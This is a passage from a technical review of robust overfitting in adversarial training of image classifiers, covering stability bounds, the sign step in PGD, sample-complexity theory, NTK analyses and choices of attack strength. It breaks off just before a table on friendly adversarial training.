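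One could test whether the learning rate matters beyond its effect on fit by training networks at different rates and comparing them at the same robust training accuracy. If the accounts based on close fitting are right, robust accuracy on test images should have fallen by about the same amount in each network. Testing the third account would require preserving shared features directly during training, without softening the labels or weakening the attack. None of the three papers reports either experiment.

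## Does the sign function in the attack harm generalization?

PGD moves each pixel by a full step however small its gradient is, so a tiny change in the network's weights can reverse the pixel's direction. Tian and Mao regard this as an important cause of robust overfitting. In their experiments, smoother versions of the attack left a smaller robust generalization gap (robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data). But the smoother versions were weaker attacks, which alone could explain the smaller gap.

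### Algorithmic stability

Tian and Mao's argument builds on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. Suppose training runs twice with the same random choices, on two datasets of n examples that differ in only one example. If the average loss on any given image differs by at most ρ (rho) between the two networks, the expected generalization gap is at most ρ. A training image differs from a new image only because it influenced the weights. If replacing it barely changes the network, its loss is therefore about the same as if the network had not trained on it.

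A common way to bound the change in the loss is to bound the distance between the two sets of weights. Suppose ordinary training makes T updates with learning rate r, each using one randomly chosen example, and the loss changes by at most G per unit of change in the weights. Each update has a 1/n chance of using the example that differs between the datasets, which can move the weights apart by up to 2Gr. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is low enough, the other updates do not increase the distance. The expected distance is therefore at most 2GrT/n, and the gap is at most G times that, so both bounds shrink as the dataset grows.

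In adversarial training, the other updates can also increase the distance. The two networks have slightly different weights, so the attack may alter the same image differently for each network, which gives them different gradients.

### The 2021 and 2022 bounds

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, showed that for a convex loss the expected distance between the weights is at most of the order of

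Gr√T + GrT/n

The first term does not shrink as n grows. They also constructed a smooth clean loss for which adversarial training reaches a distance of this order once T is at least n, so the instability is not just an artefact of a loose proof. Choosing T = n² and r = 1/n^1.5 would make the bound small, but for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images this means 2.5 billion updates at a learning rate of about 0.00000009.

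One explanation for the instability is that the gradient of the worst-case loss jumps. Jumps can occur at images that the network already fits almost perfectly. The loss gradient at such an image is close to zero, so the attack has no clear direction and its result is unstable. The proposed remedy is to add a little random noise to the weights and images during training, which makes training unlikely to land on such a point.

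Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, objected that this bound does not contain the perturbation budget. It is the same at 16/255 as at a budget close to zero. Their own bound uses the 2εB term from the analysis of unstable training, where B limits how much the weight gradient changes per unit of change in the image. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate, it is

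gap ≤ G · (2εB + 2G/n) · rT

The two networks' gradients can differ by up to 2εB at every update, so the first term grows with the budget and the length of training and does not shrink as n increases. Xiao and colleagues think this explains robust overfitting and why early stopping helps.

However, the bound does not match the timing of robust overfitting. When the learning rate varies, rT becomes the sum of the learning rates over all updates. On the usual 200-epoch schedule, about 95% of that sum has accumulated by the first learning-rate cut, but robust test accuracy starts to decline after the cut. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) instead derives bounds that change during training with the learning rate, the local shape of the loss and the noise in the gradients.

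Tian and Mao point out that the 2022 bound is also the same for every attack. Any procedure that keeps the altered image inside the box satisfies the inequality with the same 2εB, even if it does not raise the loss. The bound therefore cannot explain why some training attacks lead to larger gaps than others.

### Expansiveness

Tian and Mao add a measure of how sensitive the attack is to the weights. Let J(x, w) be the altered image that an attack produces from image x against a network with weights w. The attack's c-expansiveness is

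q_c(J) = the largest value of ‖J(x, w) − J(x, w′)‖ / ‖w − w′‖ over all images x and all pairs of weights with ‖w − w′‖ > c

Distances here are Euclidean. A low value means that similar networks receive similar altered images.

Suppose a small change in the weights moves the gradient at one pixel from +0.000001 to −0.000001, and the attack's step size α is 2/255. The sign step at that pixel changes from +2/255 to −2/255, a difference of 4/255. A raw-gradient step, α times the gradient, changes by only 0.000004/255, a millionth as much.

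The sign step would change by 4/255 even if the weights had moved by a billionth as much. Its ratio of image change to weight change therefore has no upper limit, and the definition ignores weight changes smaller than c to keep the value finite. Even then, the only general limit on the expansiveness of sign-PGD comes from the size of the box. Two altered versions of an image can differ by at most 2ε at each of its d pixel values, so they are at most 2ε√d apart. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and at a budget of 8/255 this gives

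2 × 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 3.5

The expansiveness of sign-PGD is then at most 3.5/c, which is very large when c is small. A smooth step rule has a second bound that does not depend on c but grows with the number of attack steps, because each step starts from points that earlier steps have moved apart.

### How the bound treats the sign step

The theorem allows the training attack and the test attack to differ. Let q_train and q_test be their expansiveness, F the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the image, and A the most that the weight gradient can change per unit of change in the weights. The bound is

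gap ≤ (F · q_test + G) · (2G / nA) · (1 + m + m² + … + m^T) + F · P · 2ε√d

with m = 2 + q_train · B/A. P is the probability that the two trained networks end up closer together than a chosen distance, which is also the cut-off c for q_test.

The factor m comes from tracking the distance between the two networks through one update. The existing distance carries over, which contributes 1. Differences in the gradient at a fixed image contribute up to 1 more at the highest learning rate the theorem allows. The last term, q_train · B/A, arises because the attack gives the two networks different images, so a less expansive training attack gives a smaller m.

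If the test attack is smooth, the cut-off can be zero. No two networks are closer than zero, so P is zero, the last term disappears, and the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With sign-PGD as the test attack, a cut-off of zero would make q_test infinite, so the last term has to stay. As n grows, the bound then approaches

(1 − s/D) · F · 2ε√d

where s is the largest expected distance between the two networks' weights and D is an upper limit on that distance. This constant does not shrink with more data. Tian and Mao present it as a sign of an intrinsic difficulty, while allowing that the true gap might still vanish.

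There are several reasons not to read the bound as an explanation of robust overfitting:

- It is an upper limit, so a large value is compatible with a small gap. Tian and Mao acknowledge that such bounds may be inadequate to explain poor generalization.
- Because m is at least 2, the sum grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the number of updates. It exceeds the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 within 16 updates, while a run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 makes about 78,000. Two to that power has more than 23,000 digits, so dividing by n has no practical effect, even for a smooth attack. For a convex loss the 2 becomes a 1, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.
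- The constant for sign-PGD gets larger as training becomes more stable. If replacing an example never changed the weights, s would be zero and the true gap would be zero, but the formula would give its highest value.
- For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway, so a term of 3.5F is informative only if F is below about 0.29. Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated far larger values for a ResNet-18, though their estimates are also upper bounds.

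### Replacing the sign function

The case against the sign function therefore depends on experiments. Tian and Mao replaced it with tanh(γg), where g is the pixel's gradient. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and a larger γ makes it steeper, so a very large γ almost reproduces the sign function. They also tried the raw gradient. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used the ResNet-18 setup of Rice and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps.

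As γ fell, the gap shrank on clean images, under the tanh attack used in training, and under sign-PGD. At γ = 100,000, robust accuracy on test images declined after the first learning-rate cut, as in ordinary PGD training, but at γ = 10 it did not. With the raw gradient, the gap stayed small throughout training. The trend with γ was similar on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

However, the networks trained with the raw gradient or a low γ remained vulnerable to sign-PGD, even on their training images. A small gap between training and test robustness under sign-PGD is therefore weak evidence of good generalization, because robustness that is already low on the training images cannot fall much further on the test images.

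Tian and Mao kept the step size at 2/255 for all these rules, so a smoother rule also moved pixels less, which may explain why these networks were not robust. The table applies each rule to the pixel from the earlier example. The last column gives the smallest steady gradient that would move a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the budget in ten steps.

| Step rule | Change in the step when the gradient goes from +0.000001 to −0.000001 | Gradient needed to reach 8/255 in ten steps |
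|---|---|---|
| Sign | 4/255 | any above zero |
| tanh, γ = 100,000 | 0.4/255 | 0.000004 |
| tanh, γ = 10 | 0.00004/255 | 0.04 |
| Raw gradient | 0.000004/255 | 0.4 |

With the raw gradient, a pixel whose gradient is 0.01 moves by only 0.2/255 in total. Most of the budget can go unused, and training then resembles training at a very small budget, where robust overfitting is slight or absent. The experiment changes both the smoothness of the attack and the size of its perturbations, so we cannot tell which change reduced the gap.

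The same problem affects Tian and Mao's suggestion that the usual loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training might be a side effect of the sign function. Clean test accuracy rose as γ fell, but any weaker training attack brings training closer to ordinary training, which gives higher clean accuracy anyway.

A fairer comparison would adjust the step size or the number of steps until the smooth attack raised the loss on training images as much as sign-PGD does. If the generalization gap were still smaller, smoothness would be the more likely cause.

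### Other step rules

Tian and Mao's second set of experiments comes closer to this comparison. It uses attacks whose steps are limited by different norms. The paper calls these step rules Gp, where p identifies the norm. With p = ∞, each pixel is limited separately, which gives the sign step. With p = 2, the step follows the gradient but has a fixed length. With p = 1, the step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. All these attacks clip the result to the same box of 8/255.

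Nearly all the rules with p of 1.3 or more led to marked overfitting, with gaps above 30 percentage points, and the gap tended to grow with p. At p = 2 and p = 6, robust accuracy on test images fell as training continued, while at p = 1 the network generalized well. The rule with p = 2 keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, so robust overfitting does not require the sign function.

Tian and Mao explain the trend with a lower bound on how abruptly each rule responds to a change in the gradient. If every gradient entry is at least R in size, the bound is 1/(R · d^(1/p)), which rises with p. But the expansiveness of the attack depends on this abruptness times the step size, and they used larger steps for smaller p so that the regions allowed for a single step would have equal volume. The table gives both quantities for CIFAR-10.

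| p | Step size, relative to the sign step | Lower bound on abruptness, times R | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,132 | 0.0003 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 0.018 | 0.48 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lower bound on abruptness differs by a factor of 3,072 between p = 1 and p = ∞, but the product differs by less than a factor of three. The product is only a lower bound on expansiveness, so the true expansiveness could vary more.

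A simpler explanation for the good generalization at p = 1 is that the attack is very weak. Each step changes one pixel value, and clipping limits that change to 8/255, so ten steps can alter at most ten of an image's 3,072 values. Sign-PGD was also the strongest attack of the family on the training images, so the generalization gap again tended to grow as the attack became more effective.

### Do weaker training attacks generalize better?

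Both earlier stability papers reach the opposite conclusion about weak attacks. Their bounds increase with the distance between the altered image the attack finds and the true worst one. Xiao and colleagues conclude that training with a weak attack generalizes worse. Xing and colleagues report that in deep networks, more accurate attacks such as PGD gave a smaller generalization error than a one-step method.

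These results need not conflict with Tian and Mao's, because an attack can be weak in different ways. FGSM is weak because it takes only one step, but it keeps the sign function. When the gradient at a pixel changes sign, that pixel's perturbation therefore changes by 2ε, or 16/255. The tanh attack with a low γ is weak because it hardly moves pixels with small gradients. Catastrophic overfitting can also distort comparisons between one-step training and PGD.

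Random perturbations are even weaker. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on seven datasets. Methods that mostly train on randomly drawn perturbations gave a smaller generalization error and higher clean accuracy than adversarial training, but less robustness to attacks. This fits the weaker-attack explanation. It also fits Tian and Mao's, because plain random noise does not depend on the weights and so has zero expansiveness.

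### The images that the attack produces

In their earlier paper, *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) saved networks at several points during adversarial training and ran PGD against each one to alter all the training and test images. They then trained a new network from random weights on the altered training images, without any further attack, and tested it on the altered test images. The experiment measures how hard it is to learn the distribution of altered images, which they call the "induced distribution".

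Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, gives these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with error rates converted to accuracies:

| Network that PGD attacked to make the images | Test accuracy of the new network (%) |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 95.87 |
| Random weights, before adversarial training | 93.94 |
| After 80 epochs of adversarial training | 88.62 |
| After 200 epochs of adversarial training | 75.11 |

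Every new network fitted its own training images perfectly. The altered images always stayed close to the originals because the budget was 8/255 throughout, but they became much harder to learn from as adversarial training went on.

In the 2023 experiments, most of the drop in accuracy came between checkpoints 80 and 120, when robust overfitting also appeared. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 76.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 51.0% on CIFAR-100. On a reduced version of ImageNet, both robust overfitting and the drop came earlier. On MNIST there was no robust overfitting, and accuracy stayed high. Increasing the weight penalty in adversarial training reduced both the robust generalization gap and the new network's test error.

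The correlation is fairly strong, but it does not show that harder images cause robust overfitting. The alterations depend on the network being attacked, so they might become less regular once that network begins to overfit. The attack also uses the correct label of every image, including the test images. Alterations made against an early network could therefore contain a consistent pattern for each class, which would help the new network recognise it. If the pattern were less consistent in alterations made against later networks, the new network's accuracy would fall even if the original content of the images were no harder to learn.

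Tian and Mao attribute the difficulty to local dispersion. To measure it, they add two different random noises to the same image, attack both copies and take the average squared distance between the results:

dispersion = E ‖Q(x + η) − Q(x + η′)‖²

Here Q is the attack and η and η′ are the noises. Dispersion measures the attack's sensitivity to the starting image. When it is high, similar training and test images can end up far apart after the attack, so what a network learns from one is less useful for the other. Expansiveness measures the attack's sensitivity to the weights. A small change in either the weights or the starting image can change a sign step abruptly.

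Dispersion and the new network's test error both rose during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the alterations to the images became smaller on average but more varied in direction. Tian and Mao suspect that the decision boundary becomes more complicated as the network memorises its altered training images. If so, memorisation would cause at least part of the dispersion.

They also derive a bound on the generalization gap that increases with dispersion and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Tian's version applies to every network in a class at once and requires only that the loss is bounded and does not change too quickly with the image. These conditions are too weak for the bound to hold, because a loss that is zero at the training images and high everywhere else can meet both when the images are far apart, and its gap would not shrink with n. The evidence that dispersion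 plays a role is therefore the measured correlation. *Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions* (Tian and Mao, 2025) also describes the link between the harder images and robust overfitting as a correlation.

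## Do more data and larger networks solve the problem?

More training data and larger networks raise robust accuracy, but neither guarantees that a network stays robust as training continues. Several theoretical results show that robustness can require far more examples or parameters than ordinary accuracy does. These results help explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images, but they are less useful for explaining why a network becomes less robust after its best checkpoint.

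### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d values:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is the unknown mean of the positive class, g is standard normal noise and σ scales it. The Euclidean length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has magnitude about 1. The noise scale σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

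One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. Take w = yx as the weights and classify a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. Apart from the signs of the noise terms, the score for the correct label is

‖θ‖² + σ(θ·g + θ·g′) + σ² g·g′

The first term is d. For large d, the last term is the largest source of noise, with a typical size of σ²√d. If σ² is 0.4√d, this noise is about 0.4d, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

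An attack that can change each value by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. This noise largely cancels out in the score, but not in the sum of absolute values, so the attack can lower the score by roughly εσd. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. Robust classification therefore needs on the order of ε²σ² examples, which is ε²√d at the highest noise level.

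The table gives approximate errors for this averaging classifier with ε = 0.25, σ² = 0.4√d and the entries of θ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With one example, the ordinary error is below 1% in both columns.

| Training examples | Robust error, d = 10,000 (%) | Robust error, d = 1,000,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 38 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 98 |
| 20 | 0 | 17 |
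| 50 | 0 | 0 |

When d increases a hundredfold, the classifier needs about ten times as many examples.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. Given n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector z whose entries have variance n/(n + σ²). Given only the training data, new positive examples are normally distributed around z and new negative ones around −z, with the same spread. If no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attack can subtract z from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

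With few examples, the entries of z are small enough for the attack to do this. At the highest noise level, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, almost the same as guessing, whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. This bound matches the number of examples the averaging classifier needs, except for the factor of log d.

### How the type of data changes the requirement

A second model in the same paper has inputs made only of +1s and −1s. Each value agrees with its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary classification, but linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. A classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it also needs only one example to be robust.

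This suggested that rounding would help on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The amount of data needed therefore depends on both the images and the architecture.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using PGD for both training and testing. For any given accuracy, robust classification needed many more images than ordinary classification. SVHN is the most informative case because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

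The theory does not give a number for real datasets such as CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, because the constants are unknown and photographs are not Gaussian clusters. Its limit on what any method can learn from n examples holds however long training lasts. The limit therefore applies equally to the best and final checkpoints and cannot explain the decline between them.

### How large a robust network may have to be

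*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a ReLU network with about Nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can robustly classify an entire training set of N inputs with d values each. This holds if the two classes are far enough apart relative to the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million.

Robustness on new inputs can require a vastly larger network, even when a straight boundary separates the classes. The proof constructs a difficult dataset as follows:

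1. Place points on a regular grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, at least 2ε apart.
2. Give each point a label of +1 or −1, in any pattern.
3. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for positive points and slightly below ½ for negative ones.

An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above ½. An attack can remove this information by moving that coordinate to exactly ½, so a robust classifier must use the point's position on the grid, where the labels may have no pattern. With ε = 0.1, each of the other d − 1 coordinates has five grid positions, so the grid has 25 points when d = 3 and about two million when d = 10.

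A network with too few parameters cannot represent every labelling of a large set of points. For at least one labelling, the network's robust error stays above a fixed positive level unless it has at least about (1/(2ε))^((d−1)/6) parameters. With ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 10^357 parameters.

This is a worst case. Real labels have patterns, and images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. Li, Jin and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers can describe a 784-pixel MNIST digit. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required network size grows exponentially with k instead of d. However, this result only covers attacks that stay on the surface, and PGD can also move an image off it.

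They conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks have limited expressive power, not because of the training methods. Limited expressive power could explain a ceiling on robust accuracy but cannot explain robust overfitting, because the network at its best checkpoint is a more robust classifier than at the end of training, with the same number of parameters.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proves a related theorem about networks trained without an attack. If perturbations make a dataset harder to fit, a network that minimises ordinary training error may generalise poorly under attack, because it tends to learn simple features over complex robust ones.

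### A cheaper solution: memorise the training images

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) continues this work by describing a classifier that resembles the result of real adversarial training. The classifier gives each training image's label everywhere inside the box around that image, and behaves like an ordinary classifier elsewhere. It is therefore accurate on clean test images and robust on training images, but not robust on test images.

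This classifier needs only about Nd more parameters than an ordinary one, whereas a truly robust classifier can need exponentially many. Memorisation therefore reduces the training loss with far fewer parameters. But gradient descent does not necessarily find the solution that needs fewer parameters, so Li and Li also analysed training in a simplified setting.

Each input consists of several patches. One contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. The attack can alter only the signal patch, and its budget is just below the strength of the signal. A two-layer network then learns in three phases:

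1. It learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs.
2. The signal's weight almost stops growing. The clean inputs contribute little further gradient, and the attack has removed nearly all the signal from the altered ones.
3. The network memorises the noise patches of individual training inputs, which the attack leaves unchanged.

At the end, clean test error and robust training error are near zero, but robust test error is at least about one half.

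A simulation with 20 training inputs gave 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training data, but 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy on test data. The simulation is a weak test of the theory because the signal strength and attack budget were both 10. The attack could therefore erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on new data.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) object more generally that the three phases do not explain why a network loses robustness it already had. The network in this theory partly learns the signal and then memorises noise, but it never passes through a clearly more robust stage. Li and Li use "robust overfitting" to mean the gap between training and test robustness, which their theory does explain.

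### When memorising noise does no harm

Memorisation does not always reduce robustness. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that a two-layer network can fit every attacked training example, including those with wrong labels, and still be nearly as robust as possible on new data. This combination of a perfect fit to noisy data and good generalisation is called benign overfitting.

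Their inputs form two clusters, centred on μ and −μ, with noise of roughly unit size in each coordinate. A share β of the labels may be wrong. The attack can move an input by a total Euclidean distance of r. After enough training, the robust test error is at most

β + 2 exp( −c‖μ‖² · ( (‖μ‖/C) · √(n/d) − r/‖μ‖ )² )

where c and C are constants. The bound applies when r/‖μ‖, the budget relative to the signal, is no more than (‖μ‖/C)√(n/d). The second term shrinks as the number of examples grows and rises with the budget. When it is small, the error is close to β, and no classifier can have an error below β when the wrong labels are independent of the inputs.

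The result agrees with the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Rescaling that model to unit noise gives ‖μ‖ = √d/σ. A limit of ε per value then fits inside a Euclidean limit with r/‖μ‖ = ε. The condition on the budget becomes n ≥ C²ε²σ², the same order as the number of examples the averaging classifier needed. Benign overfitting therefore occurs when there is enough data for the budget.

The main difference from the three-phase theory is the size of the budget relative to the signal.

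| | Li and Li | Wang, Zhang and Arora |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | in one patch | in the position of the whole input |
| Labels | all correct | a small share may be wrong |
| Budget relative to the signal | just below 1 | below a limit that rises with n/d |
| Effect of the attack on training inputs | removes nearly all the signal | leaves enough signal to learn from |
| Robust test error | at least about 50% | close to the share of wrong labels |

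In simulations with 100 training examples and 10% wrong labels, robust training loss approached zero and robust test error approached 10%. Larger perturbation budgets gave higher errors. Wang, Zhang and Arora see no conflict between these results and robust overfitting, because real networks also avoid robust overfitting at small budgets.

Their theorem shows that fitting attacked data perfectly is not harmful in itself, but it does not cover ordinary image classification because it requires d to be at least a constant times n². Even with a constant of 1, each image in a training set of 50,000 would need 2.5 billion values, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072.

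According to the law of robustness, as Li, Jin and colleagues summarise it, a model with p parameters that fits noisy data must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(Nd/p), under certain assumptions about the inputs. A smooth fit therefore needs about Nd parameters.

More and colleagues tried to extend this law to robust generalization. If a model with Lipschitz constant K fits its clean training data exactly, they show that its robust generalization gap under squared loss is at least

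v − K²r²

where v is the part of the loss that comes from unavoidable label noise. This lower bound is largest when r = 0, meaning that there is no attack. It therefore shows the cost of fitting noise, but not that attacks increase it. Benign overfitting also has this cost, since training error falls to zero while test error stays near β.

### Very wide networks trained for a long time

Fu and Wang offer a theory of the decline itself, based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). When the layers of a network are extremely wide, its weights barely move during training, so its output changes almost linearly with them. The kernel Θ measures how much a weight update for one image changes the output for another. With squared loss, ordinary training for a time t gives an average output of

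f(x) = Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · (I − e^(−Θ(X, X)·t)) · y

where X is the set of training images, y holds their labels and I is the identity matrix. Adversarial training replaces t with a diagonal matrix Ξ(t) (xi), which has a separate entry for each label value of each image. In this theory, the attack multiplies the error on each image by some factor. The image then has more influence on the weights, as if training on it ran faster.

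Suppose that fitting image A does not affect image B, and that the attack leaves the error on A unchanged but multiplies the error on B by 4. After time t, the remaining share of the clean error is e^(−t) for A and e^(−4t) for B. At t = 0.5, training has removed 39% of the error on A and 86% of the error on B. At t = 5, it has removed more than 99% of both. The attack changes how quickly the network fits each image but not the fit it eventually reaches.

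As training time goes to infinity, the exponential term vanishes and adversarial training produces the same network as ordinary training. Fu and Wang call this "degeneration" and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. If they are right, early stopping would help because it preserves the differences in speed. Their proof of this limit assumes small perturbations.

The theory replaces PGD with an attack that starts at the clean image, follows the gradient of the squared loss and has no fixed boundary. If the network fits the clean image exactly, this gradient is zero and the attack does not move. The final network therefore defeats its training attack but has no special protection against PGD, which starts from a random point. This failure looks more like catastrophic overfitting than robust overfitting.

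In practice, adversarially trained networks also remain far more robust than those with standard training after a normal 200-epoch run. This may be too early for the limit to apply, but the theory does not yet explain why robust accuracy on training images keeps rising under PGD.

To test their analysis, Fu and Wang optimised the entries of Ξ directly, using attacked validation images, in a method they call Adv-NTK. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with only 12,000 training images.

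| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training (%) | Infinite-width network, ordinary training (%) | Infinite-width network, Adv-NTK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| 5 convolutional layers | 11.12 | 1.65 | 23.48 |

The infinite-width networks became much more robust when Ξ was chosen well. This supports the idea that Ξ can make a network robust, but it does not show that finite networks lose robustness because the effect of Ξ fades. Some of the finite networks used for comparison also failed to train. With eight or ten layers, adversarial training at 8/255 gave them exactly 10% accuracy, the same as guessing.

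### Does extra data remove the decline or delay it?

Larger networks fit attacked training images better. Li and Li trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Robust training accuracy rose from 64.19% at a width factor of 1 to 79.82% at 2, 97.37% at 5 and 99.57% at 10. The robust generalization gap stayed large at first, then gradually narrowed in the largest networks.

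This agrees with the 2020 width tests, in which extra width improved robustness but didn't prevent the decline. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, adversarial training also needed a network of a minimum size to work at all. The smaller networks Li and Li tried learned to give the same answer for every input, even though ordinary training at the same size produced an accurate classifier.

More data makes memorisation harder for a network of fixed size, since the number of parameters known to be sufficient grows in proportion to the number of images. Adding 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 raises Nd, the number of images times the input dimension, from about 154 million to 1.7 billion. But this is only an upper limit on what the network needs, and the lower limit is of the order of √(Nd). For the larger set that is about 41,000 parameters, ignoring constant factors, which is far fewer than current networks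 typically have. These limits therefore don't settle whether an ordinary network could eventually memorise the larger set.

The 2020 experiment with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images does not show that more data solves the problem either. The extra data prevented most of the decline during that run, but the network trained on each original image once per epoch and on each extra image only about once every ten epochs. A longer run would have given it more chances to memorise both sets of images.

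A direct test would train the same network with the same learning-rate schedule on different numbers of distinct images, continuing until it fitted each set equally well under attack. If robust test accuracy then fell by a similar amount at every dataset size, extra data would only delay robust overfitting. If it fell less on larger datasets, extra data would be reducing the harm from fitting the training set closely.

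## How strong should the training attack be?

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, PGD with ten steps of 2/255 is strong enough for training. Extra steps add little robustness, and most ways of weakening the attack raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Training at a larger budget than the test budget reduces robust overfitting, but it lowers clean accuracy, and early stopping at 8/255 gives almost the same robustness.

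### Steps and step size

With a random start, a pixel can begin anywhere between −ε and +ε. If it begins at −ε and the loss is highest at +ε, the attack has to move it by 2ε. K steps of size α move it by at most Kα, so the attack can cross the whole range only if

Kα ≥ 2ε

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each pixel's allowed range is 16/255 wide, and ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255. A pixel that starts at one edge therefore has two spare steps on its way to the other, enough to take one step in the wrong direction and undo it.

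A shorter attack leaves some pixels short of the edge of the allowed range. If the starting points are uniform, no gradient changes sign, and Kα is less than 2ε, then a share Kα/(2ε) of the pixels reach the edge, and the average shortfall across all pixels is (2ε − Kα)²/(4ε). The table gives the values for ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Its compute figures include the gradient computation for the weight update.

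| Steps | Distance covered | Pixels that reach the edge (%) | Average shortfall | Gradient computations per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/255 | 37.5 | 3.1/255 | 4 |
| 5 | 10/255 | 62.5 | 1.1/255 | 6 |
| 7 | 14/255 | 87.5 | 0.1/255 | 8 |
| 8 | 16/255 | 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 20/255 | 100 | 0 | 11 |

An attack can meet the condition and still be weak, as a single step of 16/255 does. The steps must also be short enough for the gradient to stay reasonably accurate along each one.

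The attack therefore has to change when the perturbation budget does. The standard attack takes ten steps of 2/255, for a total of 20/255. At a budget of 8/255, that is 1.25 times the width of the allowed range, which is 16/255. At a budget of 16/255, the range is 32/255 wide, so the same steps can't cross it. At that budget, Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255, and Wei and colleagues used ten steps of 4/255. Both total 40/255, which is again 1.25 times the range.

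Few studies vary K alone. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks, mostly with PGD-10 at 8/255, and found no significant improvement from more than ten steps. They warn that fewer than seven steps often produce gradient masking without special precautions. Doubling K from 10 to 20 is hard to justify at this budget because it raises the computation from 11 gradients per update to 21.

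Reducing the number of attack steps, K, can be a reasonable way to save computation. In de Jorge and colleagues' comparison, PGD-2 training came within two points of PGD-10 at 8/255 with about a quarter of the computation. Its two steps of 4/255 can move a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the allowed range but not from one edge to the other, so training evidently tolerates some shortfall. However, PGD-2 became unreliable at 14/255. These comparisons used short runs or early-stopped networks, so they do not show how K affects the decline after the best checkpoint.

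The batch normalisation mode used during the attack can also be changed without extra computation. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, rescales the values in a layer by their mean and variance. While PGD runs, the network can take these statistics from the current batch or use the running averages it keeps for testing. If it uses the current batch, every PGD step also updates the running averages, which then include statistics from half-finished perturbations. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two options on six architectures. Using the running averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

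### Attacks that stop early

Some methods deliberately weaken the training attack. Friendly adversarial training, introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image. If an image fools the network after three steps, this takes far fewer gradient computations than the full attack. The method aims to keep the altered images of one class from mixing with those of another, which would make them hard to learn. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attack grows stronger without a fixed schedule.

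The budget stays the same, but the attack stops near the decision boundary instead of continuing to a point with a higher loss. Training then lowers the loss at points that may be far from the worst ones in the box.

Pang and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. They let PGD continue for a small number of steps after the first misclassification and added one more step at each of two chosen epochs. The table gives accuracies at the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 score.

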